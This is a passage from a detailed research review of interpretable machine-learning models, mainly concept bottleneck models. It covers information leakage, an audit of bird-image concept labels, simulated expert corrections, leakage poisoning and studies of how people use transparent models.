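Gao and colleagues found that making a model's weights sparser improved interpretability but reduced capability. The tasks they used were simple and written by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on a summary by leogao (2025), asked how the method could extend to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

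Later work supports some of the findings and questions others. The forum article *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026) reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits differ from the model's true computations. This can happen when a pruned network does a task in a way that the full network normally does not. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits and found explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights, far more than in ordinary models.

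Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between a sparse model's internal activity and that of an existing ordinary model. A developer could then use the readable sparse model to study the more capable ordinary one. This would be post-hoc explanation, and its value would depend on how accurate the translation was.

### Reverse-engineering trained models

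The alternative to building a readable model is to work out how a finished black box computes its answers. Anthropic's interpretability team has spent years on this, and in December 2026 it changed its priorities. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic now bases monitors of its products on such translation tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

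This supports Rudin's view that explaining black boxes afterwards is hard, but it does not show that the alternatives succeed. Steerling-8B's transformer is as unreadable as any other, and researchers can explain only simple behaviour in weight-sparse models. Anthropic's tools also have the practical advantage of working on the capable models that people already use.

Basu and colleagues compared the two approaches indirectly by testing several post-hoc methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. One method shifted the model's internal activity in the direction associated with correct detections. At its strongest setting, it corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of 65 correct detections, a better result than editing concepts in Steerling-8B. This does not show that black-box models are generally easier to correct, because both the models and the editing methods differed.

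The researchers also trained a simple classifier on Qwen's internal activity, and it separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. They conclude that the model contained the information needed to detect hazards but often did not use it. Part of that AUC may come from how they assembled the cases. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognised which cases doctors had written would have an AUC of about 0.83.

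### Use in safety-critical work

None of these studies tested an interpretable-by-design language model in live safety-critical work. In February, Guide Labs promised deployment-oriented case studies, but the June report contains benchmarks and laboratory tests. Basu and colleagues came closest, but they used stored cases on which the model performed poorly.

Steerling-8B could help a developer investigate an odd answer by listing the concepts that contributed to its wording. A clinician should not treat that list as the model's reasons for its medical advice, or expect that changing a concept will correct the advice.

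Interpretable models are more promising for tasks with a fixed set of outcomes, such as sorting patient messages by urgency. A developer could build an ordinary concept bottleneck model in which a black-box language model detects concepts such as chest pain or a possible overdose, and a points table combines them. A nurse could check each detected concept against the message, which is much easier than checking 160 contributions to every word of a reply. The developer would still have to measure how often the model missed an urgent message.

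## Audits of whether concept models rely on their stated concepts

A concept model can predict both labels and concepts accurately without using the concepts as their names suggest. Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the named concepts mean. A model with leakage may match a black box's accuracy partly by using this extra information, which the concept names don't explain. Its accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by making a model's explanations readable.

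### How a score carries extra information

Suppose a model gives two skin lesions scores of 0.51 and 0.58 for the concept "irregular border". Both scores amount to a hesitant yes. But the encoder also responds slightly to colour, so among lesions with irregular borders, benign ones tend to score about 0.51 and melanomas about 0.58. The label predictor can exploit this difference by learning

logit = −27.25 + 50 × (irregular border)

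The lesion with an irregular-border score of 0.51 then has a 15% probability of melanoma, and the one with 0.58 has 85%. A dermatologist would see almost the same explanation for opposite diagnoses. If the dermatologist agreed that the 0.51 lesion had an irregular border and set its score to 1, its probability of melanoma would jump to almost 100%.

A score of 0.51 may reflect more doubt about the border than a score of 0.99, and a label predictor can reasonably use that difference. The difference is leakage only when it reflects something other than the border.

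Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give a clear example of leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but the data contained no fours or fives. Both concepts were therefore always false, and a model relying only on them would have been right 50% of the time. Theirs was right 69% of the time, because the encoder's scores varied with how closely a digit resembled a four or a five, and the label predictor used that variation. The researchers had trained the encoder without the odd-or-even labels, so sequential training does not prevent leakage.

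Joint training can make leakage worse when a concept is missing. In another of their tests, the label depended on whether at least two of three properties were present, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained concept model reached 0.999. The joint model's scores for the two concepts also carried information about the missing one.

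### Why rounding may not remove it

Rounding the scores to yes or no would remove the leakage in the border example, because 0.51 and 0.58 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that rounding also removed leakage on artificial data with concepts unrelated to the label. Accuracy was high with the original scores but fell to about 50%, chance level, with rounded ones.

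Rounding concept scores to "yes" or "no" fails when the encoder responds to the wrong property strongly enough to change the rounded score. Suppose a small lesion and a large one both lack a blue-white veil, but the encoder responds to size and gives them veil scores of 0.2 and 0.9. These round to "no" and "yes", so the label predictor can still tell the lesions apart by size.

Answers rounded to yes or no can also carry a lot of information in combination. Eight of them have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than they expected.

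### Measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept score leaks information about the label if

I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

Suppose half of a clinic's lesions are melanomas, and 80% of melanomas and 40% of benign lesions have irregular borders. Knowing whether the border is irregular provides 0.12 bits of information about the diagnosis. A border score that always revealed the diagnosis would provide 1 bit, so 0.88 bits would be leakage. Parisini and colleagues average this excess over all concepts, and use a similar measure for information that one concept's score carries about another concept. They report that the two measures predict well how a model responds to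 corrections.

A model can score low on these measures without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied them to four designs. The excess information about the label was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The last figure is low because the energy-based model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores need not carry extra information.

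Other definitions miss other cases. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information lost when the scores are rounded, which excludes the veil example. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how closely their true values are related to the label, then tests how well the scores for the least related concepts predict the label. If those scores predict it better than the true values do, the scores must contain extra information.

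All these measures need correct concept labels for comparison, but an audit published in October 2026 shows that the most widely used image test set for concept models lacks them.

### The audit of the bird labels

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) went back to the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. They compared the online workers' original labels for each image with the labels for each species that Koh's team had derived from them by majority vote.

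Species labels and workers' labels for individual images agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers workers were certain about raises agreement to about 84%, so hesitant answers explain little of the disagreement. A species label may mark a leg colour as present when the legs are hidden in the photograph. In about 65% of the conflicts, though, a worker saw an attribute that the species label marks as absent. This can happen when males and females look different and most photographs show males.

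A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore be about 82% accurate on the species labels, but concept models are about 95% accurate. They can do this only by predicting what is typical of the species. A high score for "yellow legs" may then mean that the bird looks like one that usually has yellow legs, even if its legs aren't visible in the photograph.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the attributes alone identify a species. They gave several kinds of classifier the workers' answers for each photograph, but not the photograph itself. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Reported accuracy for common concept models is above 70%.

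The 37.5% is a reference value, not an upper limit. Only one worker labelled each photograph, and labelling mistakes make the species harder to identify. Yes-or-no labels also omit detail that an image model can legitimately use, such as exactly how brown a wing is. The figure also depends on which labels the classifier receives. Given species-level attributes, it would always be right because each species has a unique set, but those attributes describe the species rather than the bird in the photograph. An accuracy of 70% is therefore a reason to investigate a model but does not prove that it ignores its concepts.

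### Information outside the scores

Saralajew and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a finished model's outputs to find out where the extra accuracy came from. A probe that receives only the concept scores shows how much a person could in principle learn about the species from them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
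|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | per species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Concept embedding | per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | per image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Concept embedding | per image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

The concept embedding model lost 7 to 15 points when the probe had only its scores, because the vectors it passes on alongside the scores hold part of the information. A probe on those vectors recovered nearly all of the model's accuracy. The plain bottleneck predicts the label from its scores alone, so its smaller loss probably comes from differences between the probe and the original label predictor.

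For models trained on species labels, rounding the scores makes almost no difference. Parisini and colleagues say that a model with rounded scores and an independently trained encoder cannot leak by definition. In the audit, however, one encoder trained only on the concept labels still gave rounded scores that identified 72.6% of the birds. Whether this counts as leakage depends on what the concepts mean. The scores contain nothing extra if "yellow legs" describes the species, but they contain a great deal extra if it describes what a person can see in the photograph.

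### Four design choices

Saralajew and colleagues examined four design choices that could let information about the species into the scores. The most important was how much of the photograph each score could depend on. An ordinary encoder can use the whole image to score "brown head". The researchers replaced it with BagNet, a network in which each feature depends on one small square. A 33-by-33-pixel square covers about 2% of the image.

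They also compared encoders that compute all concepts from shared features with encoders that have separate features for each concept. In addition, they compared encoders trained only on concept labels with encoders trained on species as well. The table shows the results with labels per species, and its last column gives the accuracy of a probe on the concept scores.

| What each score can use | Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
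|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | separate | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33-pixel squares | separate | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17-pixel squares | separate | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel squares | separate | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33-pixel squares | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| 33-pixel squares | separate | concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

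Restricting the scores to 33-pixel squares cut species accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to the reference value, while concept accuracy fell by only about five points. Adding species labels to the training raised species accuracy to 55% but made the concepts much less accurate, because the encoder shifted its scores towards whatever distinguishes the species.

In this test, shared features made both concepts and species harder to predict, probably because several concepts had to compete for the same features.

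The remaining choice is how the encoder calculates a score:

score = length of the concept's vector × length of the image's vector × cosine of the angle between them

The angle measures how well the image fits the concept. But doubling the length of the image's vector doubles all its scores, even though no concept fits better. In a separate experiment on a standard concept model, removing both lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. The lengths therefore seem to have carried information about the species. All the models in the table use only the angle, so comparing them doesn't show how much this choice matters in combination with the others.

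The fall from 72% to 43% is only a rough measure of leakage, because BagNet differs from the ordinary encoder in other ways and some legitimate concepts, such as the shape of a bird, don't fit into a small square.

### Tests of location and occlusion

Restricting a score to a small square also lets researchers see where its evidence came from. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the square with the strongest response was close to the named body part, within 15% of the bird's size in the image. With species labels, this was true of 80% of head concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model often scored the body, wings and tail from the head, the easiest part to recognise a species by.

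With per-image labels, the figures were 59% for the head, 46% for the body and 8% for the tail. Better labels reduced the problem, but small squares alone had not. The tail result is still poor, perhaps because tails are small and sit at the edge of the bird.

An occlusion test hides the evidence for a concept and measures whether the concept's score falls. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant body part and compared the result with blurring a random area. In the model with 33-pixel squares, the score fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, about five times as much as for a random area. In the concept embedding model, it fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice as much as for a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the concept embedding model's predicted species in 19% of cases, and the concept scores would not have shown a reader why.

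Saralajew and colleagues cite a similar result for label-free models. When other researchers deleted the relevant region, the models' scores kept 87 to 90% of their value.

The audit covers only one set of bird photographs, so its percentages do not apply to medicine. A medical model may also have better labels. In Koh and colleagues' X-ray data, radiologists recorded the properties of each knee separately, so an encoder could not score well just by giving the properties typical of a class. It could still use the wrong part of an X-ray, and a hospital could test for this by hiding the bone spur and checking whether the bone-spur score changes.

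### The argument that there is no bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. Training rewards each score for containing enough information to predict its concept, but does not penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective, because a single number with enough decimal places can hold a lot of information.

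A model can classify accurately even when its concepts are meaningless. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if flat boundaries separate the classes in a network's activations, the classes will very likely stay separable with random concepts, as long as the number of concepts is proportional to the number of activations. Consistent with this, Tapli and colleagues found that replacing the concepts with random strings hardly affected accuracy.

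The architecture still forces every prediction through the scores, as described earlier. Almudévar and colleagues' point is that this limits the path and not what travels along it. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty for the rest. For yes-or-no concepts, training minimises, in simplified form,

label error + β × (concept errors) + γ × Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the raw score for concept j, and tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Suppose two lesions with irregular borders have raw scores of 2 and 4. Both predict the concept well, with probabilities of 88% and 98%, so an ordinary model could keep the difference and use it for the diagnosis. The penalty pulls both scores towards 3. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small differences unreliable.

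The penalty's effect on accuracy depends on how much the concepts leave out. In one test, models had to identify an object's shape from concepts that contained little information about shape. An ordinary concept model was still right 99.9% of the time. A strong penalty reduced accuracy to 24.9%, and the scores no longer contained measurable information about the object's horizontal position, which the researchers had left out of the concepts. On birds, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%, while a weak one raised it slightly to 78.3%.

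Almudévar and colleagues do not regard the lower accuracy as a defect, because it shows that predictions depend less on unnamed information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a related penalty reduced leakage and raised accuracy in six kinds of concept model. Both results are possible, because removing information can improve accuracy when that information misleads the label predictor, but not when the label depends on it.

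The penalty also depends on the labels. If every bird of a species has the same concept labels, an encoder that recognises the species from its head can match the target scores exactly and incur no penalty.

### The case for leakage

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embeddings, thinks researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). The paper's reason is that concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model can often be accurate only if the missing information reaches the label in another way.

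One test on bird data used only 22 of the 112 attributes. A strict model, whose stages were trained independently, was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost as well as the strict model.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the unnamed units hold the label information that the concepts lack, and the information about each named concept stays in the part that a user can correct. To encourage this, he adds a training term that penalises wrong label predictions when all the concepts have their true values. The label predictor then learns to use the named concepts even though it also has the unnamed units.

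The weights support his view that it does. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two strict models share when trained from different random starting points. Without the extra training term, the average was only 2.0.

This comparison covers only the largest weights, but hundreds of unnamed units with small weights can together decide a prediction. The increase of 26 points means that the two models gave different answers for at least 26 of every 100 birds, and a user could not learn why from the concept scores. Switching off the unnamed units, as Debot and Marra do with side channels, would show how often those units change the label.

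Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. The second point is too strong, because if a strict model's scores mean what their names suggest, they fully explain its prediction, even though they miss some of what determines the correct label. Choosing a leaky model over a strict one therefore means accepting a partial explanation in exchange for a better prediction.

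The partial explanation can mislead a user who assumes that each score reflects only the concept it is named after. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also erases the evidence of spread, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

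Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions are meant to rule out this case by keeping the unnamed information separate. He accepts that they are not enough on their own, because the label predictor must also respond properly to corrections. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a later paper he co-wrote, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions.

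For example, suppose an encoder often misses veils in dark lesions, and an unnamed unit that responds to darkness compensates by raising the probability of melanoma. When a dermatologist adds a missed veil, the unit still raises the probability, so the model counts the same evidence twice.

Verghese and colleagues trained bird models with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term and then corrected the concepts one at a time in many random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. The increases were small, and adding a penalty on harmful corrections reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% with almost no loss of accuracy.

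The defence is most convincing when nobody can extend the concept list, the model represents the unnamed information separately and visibly, and users know that the explanation is incomplete. It is much weaker when a safety check depends on reading the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may help a model exploit shortcuts and can make corrections less effective when conditions change. He considers these concerns legitimate, but regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general. That is true, but people often choose a concept model because they expect to see its shortcuts.

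### What leakage does to the accuracy gap

Part of the accuracy reported for concept models comes from information that users can't see. For example, the concept embedding model trained on per-image labels identified 67.5% of the birds. Removing the hidden vectors lowers its accuracy by about 15 points, and rounding the scores lowers it by another 13, to 38.8%. This is close to the 37.5% that the workers' own answers support. Some of the 13 points may reflect legitimate degrees of certainty rather than leakage.

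This limits what the accuracy gap on images shows. When a concept model comes within three points of a black box on birds, it shows that a model with a concept layer can be nearly as accurate, but not that a model limited to what people can see in those concepts would be. The gap for such a model is probably larger, but the bird labels are too noisy for the audit to measure it.

The arthritis results are more reassuring because the concepts nearly determine the grade. Hidden information can therefore help a model less, so equal accuracy is better evidence that transparency reduces accuracy only slightly.

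Saralajew and colleagues recommend that developers report, alongside a model's accuracy, how well a probe predicts the label from the concept scores alone, how well the true concepts predict it, and whether the scores respond to the right part of the image. A hospital comparing two skin-lesion models could then prefer one whose 72% accuracy comes mostly from visible concepts to one whose 75% accuracy mostly does not.

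## Simulated tests of experts correcting a model

A concept model that is less accurate than a black box could still be the better choice if experts can correct it. Researchers usually test this without experts. They replace the model's concept scores one at a time with the concept labels in the test data, which stand in for an expert's answers, and recompute the final prediction after each correction. Plotting accuracy against the number of corrections gives an intervention curve.

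In 2020, Koh and colleagues simulated experts correcting the concepts a model had predicted. On knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected attributes in groups and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. Corrections helped the X-ray model less when its label predictor was a weighted sum instead of a small neural network, and they could not explain why. If this is generally true, the label predictors that are easiest to read may also benefit least from corrections.

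Later tests cover larger image sets. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that raising the scores of the concepts present in each image increased accuracy on 1,000 kinds of object from 81.74% to 87.06%. For every 10,000 images, this corrected about 750 wrong labels but made about 218 correct labels wrong.

Some simulated corrections reveal part of the answer. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that classifies images from written captions. Adding the top concept of the correct class to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong, but a real expert would need to know the class to choose that concept. The bird test has a similar flaw, because a full set of species-level corrections identifies the species. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and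 colleagues (2023) corrected every concept, and the error fell to zero on birds but stayed at about 29% on photographs of skin disease.

### Choosing which concept to check

Experts have limited time, so the order of corrections matters. A policy is a rule for choosing the next concept. The simplest picks one at random. An uncertainty policy picks the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. Other policies estimate how much the answer would change the label. One that Shin and colleagues tested gives each concept the score

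expected effect = (1 − pᵢ) × D(y₀, y) + pᵢ × D(y₁, y)

Here pᵢ is the model's probability that concept i is present, and y is its current prediction. The model would predict y₀ if the expert marked the concept absent and y₁ if the expert marked it present. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

The table applies this to the melanoma model described earlier, which gave a 57% probability before any correction. The checking times are invented.

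| Concept | Model's score | Melanoma if absent | Melanoma if present | Expected effect | Time to check | Effect per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular network | 0.2 | 43% | 94% | 0.103 | 60 seconds | 0.10 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.9 | 18% | 62% | 0.037 | 10 seconds | 0.22 |
| Symmetry | 0.1 | 60% | 35% | 0.011 | 5 seconds | 0.13 |

Ranking by expected effect or by uncertainty puts the irregular network first. Dividing by the checking time puts the veil first and the network last. In the earlier example, the model had mistaken glare from the lamp for a veil. The first two policies would have checked the network first because they rely on the model's own probabilities, and the model was confident about the veil.

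On average, though, a good policy saves a lot of work. In Shin and colleagues' bird test, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 with the uncertainty policy. At five seconds per correction, that is about three and a half minutes compared with one minute. On skin disease, the expected-effect policy did best, but its advantage over random choice was smaller. The researchers also found that, with a fixed total number of corrections for a batch of images, giving more to the difficult images worked better than giving every image the same number.

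In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead fix one order of concepts before training, putting informative concepts first and avoiding near-duplicates. They train label predictors on the first 8, 16, 32 and more concepts, so an expert can stop early. They prove that the expected number of checks can grow only logarithmically with the number of concepts, K, if the probability of needing another level falls quickly enough. If each level doubles the number of concepts, that probability must halve each time. On birds, their fitted factor was 0.9636 instead of 0.5. If that factor applies to doubling levels, their formula gives growth proportional to about K^0.95, which is little better than checking every concept.

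Developers must also decide what a correction should change. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that learn how concepts vary together, so that correcting one can update the others. In its tests, setting the corrected concept to a plain yes or no usually gave the best or nearly the best label accuracy, while restricting the new value to a statistically plausible range often made concept predictions more accurate.

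### Corrections that make the prediction worse

A correction can increase the error even when the simulated expert is never wrong. Shin and colleagues found that this happened on skin disease under every policy when they trained the two stages jointly or sequentially. Leakage may be one cause, because a correction also removes any extra information in the old score.

Another cause is the way researchers record missing information. Shin and colleagues tested corrections on bird photographs for which the model already had every concept right, so the corrections should have had no effect. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. The simulated expert had entered "absent" for every attribute that was not visible. For example, it changed "black wings" to "absent" for a black tern whose wings were hidden, although the species has them.

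Using one set of attributes per species causes the opposite problem. Most black terns have black underparts, but some of those photographed have white ones. The simulated expert still answers "black", which helps the model name the species. A real person who reported the white underparts could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Corrections also can't supply a concept that the model lacks. In Shin and colleagues' artificial data, correcting every concept in the model reduced the error to zero when the concept list was complete, but left it at about 13% when half the concepts were missing. Almudévar and colleagues found that corrections made little difference on two image sets whose concepts were only weakly related to the label.

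### Training a model to receive corrections

Most concept models are trained without corrections, though concept embedding models receive random ones. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) adds as many as six more corrections to each training step, chosen by a small network. This network learns to imitate an ideal policy that is given the right label and always picks the correction that most raises that label's probability.

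Training then combines the label errors before and after the T extra corrections:

(error before + 1.1ᵀ × error after) / (1 + 1.1ᵀ)

A wrong label therefore counts about 1.8 times as much after six corrections as it does before any, which encourages the model to use the corrections.

Without corrections, the resulting bird models were about 78% accurate, compared with 79% for an ordinary concept embedding model. Correcting a random quarter of the concepts improved their accuracy by about 10%. After many corrections, the new model did better with concepts chosen at random than the ordinary one did with concepts chosen by the ideal policy.

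Setting the method to reward rapid improvement lowered the average AUC for bird concepts to 0.90, compared with 0.94 for the ordinary model. The researchers also detected more leakage. A model that responds strongly to corrections is also strongly affected by bad ones, including deliberate attempts to mislead it.

### Experts who are wrong or unsure

Replacing a score with an expert's answer helps only if the expert is right more often than the model. Koh and colleagues' bird models got about 3.4% of concepts wrong, or roughly 4 of 112. An expert who was 95% accurate and replaced all 112 scores would get about 6 wrong. The extra errors matter because Shin and colleagues found that a single wrong concept increased the species error by 25%.

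People are often unsure as well. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 online participants to describe two birds each. For each of 28 groups of attributes, participants marked the plausible options and gave each one a probability. The probabilities they gave tended to be too low for unlikely options and too high for likely ones, often 100%.

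When the researchers used these 4,984 answers as corrections, some fixed wrong labels and others made right labels wrong. In a separate test using the original workers' confidence ratings, answers averaged over a species worked much better than individual ones. The usual intervention curves for birds rely on species-level answers, so they probably overstate what one person could achieve. However, the participants were not bird experts, and about half their photographs were ones that the models usually got wrong.

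Letting people enter a probability can limit the damage. If the dermatologist is only 70% sure that the veil is glare, entering 0.3 instead of 0 raises the predicted probability of melanoma from 18% to 29%. But models trained only on answers of 0 or 1 handle values in between badly. In simulations with chest X-rays and handwritten digits, Collins and colleagues found that even mild uncertainty made corrections much less useful. Including uncertain labels in training helped, although too much uncertainty did harm.

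They also had to guess how likely people meant by "probably", which the workers who labelled the original bird photographs could use to say how sure they were. The results changed substantially with the probability assigned to that word. Asking for exact probabilities avoids the guess but takes people much longer.

### Leakage poisoning

Experts' corrections would be most valuable on unfamiliar inputs, such as a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that corrections can fail on such inputs.

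The problem occurs in models that give the label predictor information beyond the named concepts. In a concept embedding model, even a corrected concept is passed on as a vector computed from the image. Noise in the image corrupts this vector, so the label predictor still receives corrupted information after the expert has corrected every concept. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

A plain concept bottleneck model is less accurate when concepts are missing. But once every concept has been corrected, it gives the same results for noisy and clean images, because each correction replaces the concept's score with a fixed value.

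The researchers propose that a corrected model should, at minimum, be as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only the corrected concepts. A model that falls below this standard would be more accurate if it ignored the image. In tests with random black and white specks on the images, most models with extra paths often fell below an estimate of this standard.

Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept's vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

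vector = fixed part + (1 − H(pᵢ)) × image-dependent part

H measures how uncertain the model is about a concept, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for a probability of 0.5. A concept with a probability of 0.95 keeps about 71% of its image-dependent part, and one with a probability of 0.5 keeps none. Noisy images usually make the probabilities less certain, which removes most of the corrupted information. Training also switches off image-dependent parts at random and rewards the model for predicting the correct label from the fixed parts alone.

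MixCEM's largest improvement came on noisy animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual concepts. After corrections, it was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate than a concept embedding model and 41 points more accurate than the version trained to receive corrections. On clean images without corrections, it was at most about two points less accurate than the best concept model.

Without an expert, MixCEM still loses much of its accuracy on noisy images. With a quarter of the bird concepts, its accuracy was 74.5% on clean photographs but only 29.7% when specks covered 5% of the pixels. The concept embedding model's accuracy fell to 24.1% on the noisy photographs. The remedy also depends on the model becoming uncertain, so an unfamiliar image that produces confident scores could still poison the prediction. And if the noise prevents the expert from recognising a concept, the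 expert cannot correct it.

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) found that, on artificial and simple arithmetic tasks, models whose label predictors had a form close to the true rule recovered better when researchers corrected concepts under heavy noise. Developers can rarely choose a label predictor this way in medicine, where the true rule is usually unknown.

### Learning when to hand over

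All these tests assume that someone decides when to consult the expert. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train a system to make that decision for each concept and for the final label. For each one, the system either gives its own answer or hands over to a person who may be wrong. Ideally, training would minimise this total over all the concepts and the label:

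- 1 for each wrong answer by the model
- λ for each handover, plus 1 if the person is wrong

The developer sets λ, the penalty for consulting a person. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a concept and the expert has a 10% chance. With λ = 0.1, the expected loss from consulting the expert is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is below the model's 0.3, so the system should consult the expert. With λ = 0.25, the expected loss rises to 0.35, so the model should decide. The total loss is too difficult to minimise directly, so the researchers minimise a smoother substitute and prove that this leads to the same decisions under certain conditions.

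On artificial data with perfect experts, the system handed every label to the experts when λ was very low. It decided about 30% of labels itself at λ = 0.05 and about 83% at λ = 0.15. On everyday objects, where people's labels were sometimes wrong, it reached 98.4% accuracy with λ = 0 while deciding 82% of labels itself. A black box that could also hand over labels reached 94.7%. But the concept system had an advantage because its simulated experts answered every question about concepts correctly, and the black box received no such answers.

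In the bird test, the simulated expert could be wrong about concepts but was always right about the species. Handing over concepts gave no benefit beyond handing over the species decision. It could still help with individual photographs. For one picture of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, the system handed over only five of the 112 concepts, and the answers changed a wrong species to the right one.

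Pugnana and colleagues assume a single expert and set the same penalty for asking the expert about a concept as about a label, although a concept is usually easier to judge. A hospital would also need records of its doctors' answers to train the system, and might need to retrain it when the staff changed.

### What a perfect expert leaves out

A simulated expert corrects whatever concept the researcher chooses, but a real user who isn't told which concept to correct has to notice that something is wrong. Some participants in Bogani and colleagues' experiments never changed a concept. Users can also introduce errors. Suppose a model gets one of ten concepts wrong, and a user catches the mistake half the time, which removes 0.5 errors per case on average. If the same user wrongly changes each of the nine correct concepts 5% of the time, that adds 0.45 errors, for a net reduction of only 0.05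 errors per case.

The time people spend checking concepts can also cancel the benefit. *Measuring What Matters* proposes measuring work saved as the share of cases the model decides minus the average share of concepts people check. If checking concepts raises the share of cases the model decides from 20% to 40%, it saves work only when people check fewer than 20% of the concepts on average. This assumes that every concept takes equally long to check, but the measure can be adjusted for concepts that take more or less time.

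Intervention curves also don't show how well the expert would have done alone. A radiologist who has checked all ten knee concepts may not need the model to grade the arthritis. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a concept model together might outperform either one, but say that only careful studies with people could establish this.

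## Experiments with lay users and professionals

To test whether transparency improves people's decisions, researchers have to give two groups the same predictions and show only one group how the model reached them. If they instead compare people who have an interpretable model with people who have no model, any improvement could come from the predictions alone.

### Apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of its inputs. Some had a version with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others had a version with eight. Half of each group could see the weights, while the other half saw only the predicted price. The predictions were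 the same whether or not the weights were visible, so the experiments isolate the effect of transparency.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. They only had to remember that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

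Participants who understood the model did not make better use of it. Their estimates for ten ordinary apartments were no closer to the model's predictions than those of participants who had the eight-input black box. The model was more accurate than the participants, so both groups would have done better on average by adopting its predictions.

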